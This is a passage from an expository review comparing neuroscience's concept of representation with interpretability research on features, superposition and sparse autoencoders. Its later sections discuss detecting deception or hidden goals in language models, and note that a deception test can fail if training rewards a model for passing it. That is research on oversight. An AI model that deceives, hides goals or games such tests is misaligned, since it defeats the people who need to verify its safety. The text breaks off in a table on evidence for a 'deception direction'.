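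During the round table, Cao said that she and colleagues from several fields had been preparing a taxonomy of the senses of "representation", and that every sense in it requires a representation to be used and usable. *Use and usability* (2026) compares the concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science. Favela responds to such lists that if "representation" can mean several things, scientists should just name the one they mean.

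Machery now prefers to leave the concept of representation loose. Biologists have done well with an imprecise idea of the gene, which lets people who study molecules talk to people who study behaviour. A precise definition might have suited one group and excluded the other. He accepts that loose concepts cause mistakes but thinks science often advances when ambiguous words let ideas move between fields. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how genetics would have developed with a stricter definition.

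Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa also defend ambiguity, but for a different reason. They point out that even if ambiguity has benefits, scientists still need to know when those benefits outweigh the harm. They argue instead from the purpose of the concept of representation, which is to help explain how nervous systems make perception, memory and decisions possible. Scientists don't yet know whether a successful explanation will refer to single neurons, networks or changes over time, or which properties of the world it will have to mention. "Memory" and "decision-making" are themselves imprecise. A strict definition of representation now could therefore rule out the right explanation.

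They still reject ambiguity that scientists could easily avoid, and uses of the word "representation" that serve only someone's career. A reader of their essay objected that scientists who don't know what a good explanation looks like may not recognise one, and that no number of correlations can settle what neural activity means. The first objection seems too strong, since scientists have often recognised a good explanation without having described it in advance. Whether the second holds depends on the dispute about purpose, because evidence about evolution, learning and use is more than a set of correlations.

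Their argument also applies better to the general concept of representation than to individual papers. Scientists can report precisely whether they decoded a signal, stimulated a cell or compared correct responses with mistakes, even if they don't yet know what representation will turn out to be.

Krakauer thinks this tolerance misses what matters most. When Favela and Machery suggested that imprecision might be useful, Krakauer called it a "sad fate" for such a deep and important concept. He is certain that mental representations exist. People can imagine a building that nobody has built, change it in their minds and then draw it. Brain injury can take away the ability to represent shapes in this way while leaving language intact. Krakauer argues that science has to explain this ability, but that most intelligent behaviour doesn't need it, since an arctic fox, for example, survives without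 wondering what ice is.

Krakauer complains that neuroscientists borrowed the word "representation" for something much simpler. Physiologists who study the stretch reflex rarely say that a sensor in the muscle represents the muscle's length. When researchers find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, they are more likely to call it a representation, because the task involves thinking. Using the same word then makes it seem that they have begun to explain thought. Krakauer says he would not police anyone's language, but he thinks neuroscientists should describe such findings as information. He expects brain data to help choose between psychological theories, though he doubts that the final explanations will be about neurons.

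Krakauer is right to warn that a correlation can easily pass for an explanation, but he defines representation much more narrowly than most. In the round table, he described it as a conscious, overt moment of use, though he also accepted that some representations are unconscious. He said that a memory nobody is recalling is not yet a representation, but is stored in a form the brain can turn into one. Machery objected that a map of Paris buried in his garden would still be a map of Paris. Cao argued that a memory stored in a regular form, ready for retrieval, is much closer to a representation than information the brain could never use. Krakauer agreed about the buried map, but said that a map someone has already drawn is different from one they have yet to draw from memory.

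## Features and superposition in artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks often use the word "feature" without an agreed definition, much as neuroscientists use "representation". But they have the advantage of being able to train small networks on made-up data whose features they chose, then check how each network stored them. These experiments show how a layer can hold more features than it has units, and some researchers think brains do the same.

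### Four definitions of a feature

We could count any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Researchers mostly use one of four narrower definitions, and each has trouble with some case:

- A feature is a property that people can name, such as "mentions a dog". However, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses this example to argue that the definition is too narrow.
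- A feature is a direction in activation space. We can treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. However, random directions would count as features too, and some properties seem to need more than one direction. According to Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, researchers have found the months of the year arranged in a circle inside language models, and a circle takes up two dimensions.
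- A feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably give its own unit. *Toy Models* prefers this definition but accepts that it is slightly circular. Training can also produce units that respond to several things in networks with units to spare, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out.
- A feature is whatever a sparse autoencoder returns. However, a sparse autoencoder also returns features for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and many of them are easy to describe in words.

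The problem with random directions affects everyday research, because a researcher can find a convincing meaning for a direction that the network may never use. This can happen because sentences that lie close together in the network's activation space tend to be similar. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences with the highest values along a direction and asked people to look for a pattern. People found one in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

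### More features than dimensions

Theories of superposition usually start from an additive model. Suppose the input has *n* features with values *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, and a layer has *m* units. Each feature has its own direction, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ. The layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ.

Researchers write this as *h* = *Wf*, where the columns of *W* are the directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that programs use in place of words. The list for "tie" is a sum of several directions, and the most important lie close to words about clothing and competition records.

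If there are no more features than units, their directions can all be perpendicular, and a decoder can measure one feature without picking up any other. With more features than units, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so measuring one feature also picks up part of others. Researchers call this *interference*.

In the simplest case, two features share one unit. Each is either present (1) or absent (0), and each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. Their directions are +1 and −1, so *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of recovering the features from *h*. A decoder with a threshold treats a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second. A linear decoder makes the best straight-line prediction. If each feature is present 1% of the time, they give these estimates:

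| Features present | *h* | Threshold estimates of *f*₁ and *f*₂ | Linear estimate of *f*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.01 |
| First only | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.51 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.01 |

The threshold decoder is wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability *p*², or once in 10,000 inputs here. It leaves *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance unexplained, about 1% here, and that share approaches zero as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in *h* comes from the other feature and a linear decoder can't filter it out. If its estimate of *f*₁ rises when *h* goes from 0 to 1, that estimate must fall by the same amount when *h* goes from 0 to −1.

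If the layer instead stored only the first feature, it would miss the second in 1% of inputs. With a shared unit, the threshold decoder misses both features, but in only 0.01% of inputs. Sharing produces less total error whenever *p* is below one half.

*Toy Models* describes small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a trained network stored only the two most important ones, along perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide layer could in principle hold a huge number of rare features with little interference.

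Such arrangements fail when too many features are present at once, as distributed codes do when several things appear together. If three features are represented by directions 120° apart in a plane, a threshold decoder can exactly recover any feature that appears alone. But if all three are equally present, their directions cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were present.

Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can recover all the features to a chosen accuracy. Whether a set meets this definition can depend on which decoders we allow. In the two-feature example, a linear probe would explain only half of each feature's variance, so a researcher might conclude that the network had barely stored the features, even though a simple threshold could recover them almost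 completely.

Interference can also help. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of text. Words that often appeared together could end up with overlapping directions, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle because months close together in the year tend to appear in the same passages. The circles in language models might therefore come from 12 separate, correlated features. If so, they aren't strong evidence against treating each feature as a single direction.

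### Polysemantic units and mixed selectivity

A unit can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, for reasons other than superposition, although people often take polysemantic units as a sign of it. Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the same rotation as in the earlier example of two cells. Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition by Prieto's definition.

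Random variation during training is another possible cause. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic units in a trained model.

Mixed selectivity differs from superposition. In the earlier example of the monkey and the lever, one cell was useful because it fired only for the combination of a red light and a high tone. Cells like this increase the number of dimensions in a population's activity, while superposition fits many features into few dimensions. Superposition also works best when most features are absent most of the time, but in experiments on mixed selectivity, every variable has a value on every trial. For example, the light is always either red or green.

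Some researchers use the terms more loosely. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, treat mixed selectivity and polysemantic responses as the same thing and write that superposition typically produces them. This is reasonable if "mixed selectivity" covers any neuron that responds to several features. But the additive model produces only linear mixing, which wouldn't have helped the monkey with its task.

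### Looking for meaning in single units

Researchers looked for meaningful units long before they had a theory of superposition. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that inspected the units of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In 2021 Goh and colleagues reported units in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. Much like concept cells in people, each of these units responded to one subject, such as Spider-Man, in photographs, drawings and written words.

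By then, researchers already had reason to doubt that such units were especially important. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues silenced units in image-recognition networks and found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it. This is stronger evidence than Thomas and French had for their similar argument about monkeys, because Morcos and colleagues removed units from the working network, not just from an analysis. The result shows that researchers can't safely ignore the units they find hard to label. Selective units may still contribute to performance, since other units may have done the same job when the selective ones were silenced.

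*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The researchers gave it records from a hospital emergency department and tested whether any of its 2,304 units responded to just one kind of diagnosis. For each unit and diagnosis, they calculated a *surprisal*, which is high if few other units are as informative about that diagnosis. A unit's selectivity was the share of its total surprisal that came from a single diagnosis, so a perfect grandmother cell would score 1.

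The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations in a task where the network predicted transfers to intensive care. In two of the four tasks, the best unit was statistically significant, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. The published surprisal implies that the congenital malformations unit was only about the fifth most informative unit for that diagnosis. The scores also depend on which diagnoses were on the list, and an association doesn't show that the network uses the unit.

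### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features don't correspond to individual units, researchers need another way to find them. Since about 2023, the most popular method has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Many researchers call the autoencoder's units *latents*, which avoids assuming that they match the larger network's features.

Write *x* for the activations of one layer. The autoencoder computes the activation *a*ᵢ of each latent by weighting and adding the numbers in *x*, and sets any negative result to zero. It then rebuilds the layer's activations as

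*x̂* = *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where *k* is the number of latents, *d*ᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent *i*, and *b* is a constant. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*a*₁|*d*₁| + *a*₂|*d*₂| + … + *a*ₖ|*d*ₖ|).

This quantity adds a penalty on activity to the error in rebuilding the data, like the one Olshausen and Field minimised for patches of photographs. Multiplying by |*d*ᵢ|, the length of the direction, stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by making activations tiny and directions very long.

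Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders directly to that work, but the methods differ in two main ways. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best strengths for every patch, while an autoencoder computes them in one quick step, which may not find the best combination. Olshausen and Field wanted patterns that described photographs well, while people who use sparse autoencoders usually want the directions that the network itself uses. This is a stricter goal, because directions can describe activations well without being the ones the network uses.

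### Millions of latents in a language model

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three autoencoders on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and each autoencoder explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

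Many latents had clear meanings. One was active for both text references to the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Similarly, the human unit for the Sydney Opera House responded to both pictures of the building and its written name. When Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of particular latents, the model's writing changed in ways that fitted the latents' apparent meanings. These interventions are better evidence than a list of examples, but Shi and colleagues point out that the published cases were selected successes and that the researchers tuned the strength of each change by hand.

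The results were also incomplete. The reconstructed activations left up to about a third of the variance unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were active at least once.

### Latents that split and combine

A larger autoencoder often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger autoencoder, it split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. The larger autoencoder may have found finer features, or it may have split the latent just because splitting lowers the penalty. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on data with exactly two features, in which 1,000 randomly built latents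 often had a lower combined error and penalty than the best two latents.

Leask and colleagues asked whether the latents could be *canonical* units, meaning that the set is unique and complete, and that no latent in it can be divided further. To test completeness, they added latents from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder must have been missing information.

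To test whether a sparse autoencoder's latents can be divided, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the latents' directions. It broke many of them into simpler parts. For example, the direction for "Einstein" split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The second autoencoder had 2,304 parts available and used about four for each direction. It explained about 55% of the variance in the first autoencoder's 49,152 directions.

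The penalty on activity helps explain why a latent can represent a combination of properties. Suppose a network stores "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions. If the autoencoder has a latent for each, a blue square has a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" latent can rebuild the same activations with a penalty of about 1.41λ. In the earlier example, one pattern covering both pixels had a lower penalty than two separate patterns for the same reason. An autoencoder with enough latents can therefore get a lower penalty by learning the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes than by learning the six individual properties, even if the network stores only those six.

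This doesn't prove that "Einstein" is an artefact, since a network might well use a direction for one person that resembles the directions for scientists and Germany. Leask and colleagues split the directions into parts but did not test whether the language model uses those parts separately.

The same penalty can also leave gaps in a latent's responses. Shi and colleagues describe a latent that was active for words beginning with S but inactive for "short". The autoencoder had a separate latent for "short", which also carried the information about the first letter. When researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply, while switching off any other latent had little effect. Examining only the words that activated the S latent most would not have revealed the gap.

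### Autoencoders held near random directions

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried these tests on autoencoders that had been unable to learn freely. They gave each latent a random direction and allowed training to move it only a limited distance, keeping its *cosine similarity* to the starting direction at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones:

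| Test | Ordinary | Held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting a latent's activity from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing would give 0.5 on the two accuracy scores. These results show that a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features. But the restricted latents could have learned a lot while staying "near random". A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to that start. By comparison, two unrelated directions rarely have a similarity above 0.06 in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of the main model that Korznikov and colleagues studied.

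When the researchers fixed the random directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and success at editing facts fell to about 0.6. The score for detecting a concept from one latent hardly changed, so that test seems to be the least useful of the four. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checked a widely used set of tests in other ways and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

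Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9% of them and the others almost none. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the method itself.

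### Latents that don't come back

If latents match real features, training the autoencoder again should produce the same ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, an older language model, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

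Removing the stable latents worsened both the reconstructed activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

Together, the unstable latents filled much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. This could happen if, for example, a network uses every direction in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with axes pointing north and east, and another with axes pointing north-east and south-east. None of the axes match, but both pairs describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. Features confined to a shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while other features almost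 always did. They do not claim that this explains every unstable latent.

It may be a mistake to ask which latents are the real features in this part of the space, because the network may have no privileged set of axes there. It would be more reliable to claim that the network uses the plane. Some instability also comes from the training method. A simpler type of autoencoder had almost no unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

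Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the procedure on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of its latents were stable, but many still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. Testing for reproducibility therefore revealed a failure that was not apparent from the descriptions. This test is necessary but not sufficient, because every autoencoder could make the same mistake, as they might with "blue square".

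### Whether brains use superposition

The case for superposition in brains is mostly indirect. People can recognise an enormous number of things, most of which are absent at any moment, and neurons have thresholds. Small artificial networks use superposition under similar conditions. Many biological neurons also respond to several unrelated things, as we would expect with superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* speculates in passing that the ability to compress information may help explain the success of both biological and artificial networks.

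Liu and colleagues show how superposition could mislead researchers who compare brains with each other or with artificial networks. They considered two networks that store the same *n* features along unrelated random directions, where each network has *m* units and *n* is much larger than *m*. They calculated that standard measures of similarity would give the pair a score of about *m*/*n*, where 1 means a perfect match. With 100 units in each network and 10,000 features, the score would be only about 0.01.

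In trained vision and language models, Liu and colleagues found that the latents of sparse autoencoders matched better across models than the raw activations did, as we would expect if the models use superposition. Their work shows how superposition would affect such comparisons, but it doesn't show that brains use superposition, because they did not test brain recordings.

Neurons that respond to unrelated things are, on their own, weak evidence of superposition. Such responses could also come from a rotated code, mixed selectivity, or software that recorded two neurons as one. Some brain areas may also have more neurons than they need to represent each feature separately. The numbers assumed by Waydo and colleagues imply that the medial temporal lobes have more than 30,000 neurons for each kind of object a person recognises. A neuron there could therefore respond to many kinds of object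 even though the area has enough dimensions to keep them separate. But if features also include the details of objects and events, there could be far more features than neurons, and nobody knows how to count them.

Khosla and colleagues found consistent tuning across individuals, which counts against the version of superposition in which each brain gives its features random overlapping directions. Under that version, single neurons in different brains should not match better than random mixtures of neurons do. Superposition could still be compatible with consistent tuning if similar experiences lead different brains to similar arrangements, as the pattern of words in the text shaped the circle of months.

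Noise may be another obstacle. Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma, who modelled neurons that mix their responses to several stimuli. Mixing made the individual stimuli harder to recover, and in their simulations it did more damage than halving the strength of the neurons' responses. However, every stimulus in their model was always present, and they did not allow a decoder with a threshold. These conditions are poor for superposition, so the result doesn't show how well it would work with rare features.

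Sparse autoencoders could help researchers search brain recordings for features, but finding interpretable latents would not be enough to show superposition. An autoencoder can produce latents with clear meanings, and even latents with gaps like the one at "short", when the underlying features are perpendicular and so not in superposition.

To test directly for superposition in the brain, researchers would need to record nearly every neuron in a population and recover more features than there are neurons. Most experiments can't show this because they vary too few things. Rigotti and colleagues, for example, recorded 237 neurons but tested only 24 conditions. The features would also have to vary independently. Otherwise researchers could seem to recover extra features by guessing them from others, much as someone who knows that a passage mentions December can guess that it mentions Christmas.

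## Whether interpretability must define a feature first

Researchers haven't settled what a feature is, so they can't count the features in a brain or a language model. Some think interpretability, the study of how artificial networks work inside, needs a definition before anyone can rely on its results. Others expect to manage without one, as neuroscientists have managed without a definition of "representation".

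### The argument from precedent

The case for carrying on without a definition has four premises:

1. Neuroscientists worked for about a century with concepts they had not defined.
2. They made progress anyway.
3. Their loose concepts did no serious damage.
4. Interpretability resembles neuroscience in the ways that matter.

If all four are true, interpretability researchers can probably do without a definition of "feature".

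Neuroscientists lacked shared definitions, but their individual experiments were often exact. Hartline said what he meant by a receptive field and described the spot of light he mapped it with. Interpretability researchers also lack a shared definition of "feature". According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), they use the term for single units, for directions and for the parts of a *circuit*, a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour. The ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level at which to study a network, but researchers can still state which sense they are using in each paper. The neuroscience precedent supports working without a shared definition only if each paper's definition is clear.

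Receptive fields gave physiologists what Venturelli called a problem agenda. Neuroscientists learned a great deal about what makes cells fire and what happens when the cells are stimulated or silenced, but much less about what their activity stands for. They can make a mouse freeze by reactivating tagged cells, yet nobody has worked out what an unknown memory contains from its engram. People who hope to find deception or hidden goals inside an AI system need to know what its activity stands for, which is the kind of knowledge neuroscience has had the most trouble getting.

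The claim that loose concepts did no serious damage is the weakest of the four. Barwich argues that the vagueness of "grandmother cell" led people to misread highly selective neurons, and we can't know what neuroscience would have achieved with stricter terms. Still, these mistakes mostly wasted time, and other laboratories had decades to correct them. But a company that releases an AI system because its researchers found no sign of deception may discover their mistake only after the system has done harm.

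Interpretability resembles neuroscience in its methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a linear probe is essentially the same tool as *multi-voxel pattern analysis*, which decodes information from brain scans. Hu and colleagues describe a similar history in both fields, where researchers first found selective units and only later asked how much those units mattered. Neuroscientists now borrow from interpretability too. For example, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes monkey visual neurons in words, as others had done for artificial units. Old mistakes can carry over with the methods, such as assuming that a system uses whatever a researcher can decode from it. But the two fields differ in how much of the system researchers can reach and in what people want to do with the results.

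### Claims about what a model lacks

Physiologists usually report what they have found. Gross only had to find some face cells to show that monkeys have them. AI developers may want to claim that something is absent, such as a hidden goal in a model, and finding a thousand harmless features doesn't establish that. They would need a complete list of what the model represents and a way to recognise a goal on that list.

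If the concept of a feature is loose, nobody can tell whether a list of a network's features is complete. If a feature is whatever a sparse autoencoder returns, the list is complete by definition, but it may omit things that the network uses. If a feature is a property that people can name, the list leaves out anything nobody has thought of.

A good reconstruction score doesn't help much either. Suppose 300 equally strong features are active at each token, and another feature of the same strength is active at only one token in a million. The rare feature accounts for about one part in 300 million of the total activity, so an autoencoder could miss it and still score almost perfectly. A hidden goal might be active just as rarely, and autoencoders mostly missed the rarer features even in artificial data. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may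 fail unexpectedly.

John Wentworth, who works on making AI pursue the goals people intend, gives a further reason to want exact concepts in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). He thinks an approximate concept is fine if it stays approximately right everywhere, but not if it fails completely in some circumstances. His example is a device that leaks radio signals. The designers ensure the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside, but a spy still recovers information from it. For instance, if the secret is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, yet a leak of 0 reveals that the secret is 0. If the designers had required zero *mutual information*, meaning that knowing the leak doesn't reduce uncertainty about the secret, no spy could have learned anything from it. A rough test for deception could fail in the same way if training rewarded a model for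 passing it.

This is a good argument against certifying that a model lacks something, but not a reason to stop all other research until someone defines a feature. Even with a definition, researchers would have to find everything that met it to complete the list, and they would also need a definition of "goal". For some purposes they could do without the list, for example by proving a limit on a model's outputs directly from its weights, or by restricting what the model has permission to do.

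### A formal definition of a concept

Wentworth wants to work out the theory first. He thinks polysemantic units appear because researchers pick something easy to measure, such as a unit or a direction, and assume it is the natural unit of meaning. In his view, the right units of meaning depend on the system and its environment, and researchers have to discover them.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose conditions that don't depend on any particular network. A *latent* here is any quantity that a learner infers instead of observing, which is broader than the autoencoder units of the same name. They imagine two learners that make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different latents, and ask when one learner can be sure that its latents will translate into the other's. Translation is guaranteed for a latent that meets two conditions, which apply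 to observations divided into parts:

- Once we know the latent, one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- We can work out the latent from either part alone.

Suppose a biased die lands on six 30% of the time, and 1,000 rolls are split into two batches of 500. Someone who already knows the die's bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. Either batch alone also gives an estimate of the chance of a six that is within about 4 percentage points 95% of the time. The bias therefore meets the first condition exactly and the second approximately.

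The reason such latents translate is clearest when both conditions hold exactly. Suppose either batch alone determines one learner's latent, *A*, and the batches are independent given another learner's latent, *B*. The value of *A* computed from the first batch must then always match the value computed from the second. Once we know *B*, these two values are also independent, and independent values can always match only if neither varies, so *B* determines *A*. If either batch alone also determines *B*, and the batches are also independent given *A*, the same reasoning shows that *A* determines *B*, so the two latents carry the same information.

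*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to interpretability. If activations along some directions in a network meet both conditions, they carry approximately the same information as what a person would call the bias of the die. A researcher could then name those directions without guessing from examples. None of the working definitions of a feature links something inside a network to something outside it in this way.

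The theory is still far from providing a practical test. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth calls natural latents a foothold and writes that the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment is still wide open. The theory's inventors have also revised it. In a post about *Natural Latents*, they call an earlier paper "mediocre" because its guarantees came with a confusing caveat.

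Critics who commented on *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025) think the theory generalises too quickly about concepts from a few examples. One doubts that love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work, would be natural concepts for an AI system. Another thinks that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy. Safety researchers face a further problem, because a network might have one natural concept for honest answers and another for answers that look honest, and a researcher could not tell which one she had found by checking that it met the two conditions.

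### What full access changes

Neuroscientists may have needed loose concepts partly because they could observe so little of the brain's activity. Researchers who study an artificial network can read or change any activation and test millions of inputs. They can also copy the network, change one copy and compare the two on identical inputs, which nobody can do with a brain.

This access makes some old questions easier to answer. *Letting the neural code speak* notes that seemingly uninterpretable neurons can turn out to be clearly selective when researchers use more varied stimuli. Researchers can easily test varied stimuli on a network, but the unlimited possible inputs include many that nobody will think to try.

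Exact interventions can also have unclear results. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers disabled some *attention heads*, components that move information between words in a language model's input. Later components partly compensated, by amounts that varied with the input, so the change in the output can understate what a head normally contributes.

### A neuroscientist's view of a microprocessor

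In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what neuroscience's methods can reveal when researchers have complete access to a system. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64, which engineers understand completely. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out all its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours, and counted a spike whenever a transistor switched on.

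First they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, so a neuroscientist who called one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong.

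Recording was no more reliable. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors were not directly related to it. A statistical test for influence between regions of the chip found some real connections but missed others. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns, some of which closely matched real signals, including the chip's clock. This result was correct but explained little about how the chip processes information.

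Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, which work very differently. They also simulated only the start of each game. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and interpretability researchers can often design inputs that make a network do something close to that. The study is good evidence that complete access to a system isn't enough to understand it, but it doesn't show that nobody could learn more from that access.

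"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" doesn't clearly support defining terms first, either. Its tests for tuning and for the effects of damage were already exact, but their results were still misleading. Using these methods did not reveal the concepts engineers use to explain the chip, such as an adder or a register (a small store for a number). Jonas and Kording think a correct guess about a system's structure would be fairly easy to test, and that the hard part is finding it among so many possibilities.

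### Treating the unit as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues offer a way to proceed without settling on a definition. They draw six principles from the history of neuroscience:

- Every finding depends partly on the method of measurement, so researchers should check whether another method gives the same answer.
- The choice to study units, directions, circuits or whole populations is itself a hypothesis. Someone who finds a selective unit should ask whether the rest of the population also carries the information.
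- Information that researchers can decode may play no part in the computation. Language networks can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.
- Showing that a component matters doesn't show what it does.
- Knowing what each component does doesn't show how the components depend on one another.
- Researchers should look for what stays the same when conditions change. Some circuits in language models follow much the same steps throughout training, even when different components carry them out.

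An experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement illustrates the point about dependence. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. Apparently, each side could hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have revealed this, and might have suggested that the area hardly mattered.

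On this approach, researchers can begin with a rough idea of a feature and revise it when the evidence points to a different level. Kuffler did something similar when he enlarged the definition of the receptive field. But the principles don't specify how much evidence is enough or help anyone show that a list of features is complete.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom. Researchers could use such a scale to report what they have shown, even if they disagree about what a feature is.

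Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that people use "feature" for both the *vehicle* of a meaning, such as a direction, and its *content*, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also doubt that a network has a single correct set of parts. Biologists study molecules, cells and organs without deciding which level is the real one, and autoencoders that divide a network more or less finely might likewise each be useful for different purposes.

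Wentworth, by contrast, thinks there are natural units to discover. The repeated autoencoder runs on GPT-2 give each side some support. The latents that were stable across runs suggest there is something to discover, but where the latents were unstable, the choice of parts may be up to the researcher.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more hopeful about formal definitions. It notes that interpretability researchers also have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and proposes that a mathematical theory of how networks learn could make the field's basic assumptions precise. This need not conflict with Hu and colleagues' approach, because experiments can continue while the theory develops.

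### "This direction represents deception"

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model's activations and claims that it represents deception. Her claim has at least six parts, and each needs its own evidence:

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Activity along the direction is higher for deceptive outputs than for honest ones, including examples she did not use to find it | New deceptive and honest examples look the same |
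| Selectivity | Activity stays low for honest outputs that resemble deceptive ones in other ways, such as fiction | Activity follows some other property when that property and deception come apart |
| Invariance | The same direction works for different kinds of deception, topics and instructions | It works for outright lies but not for concealment |
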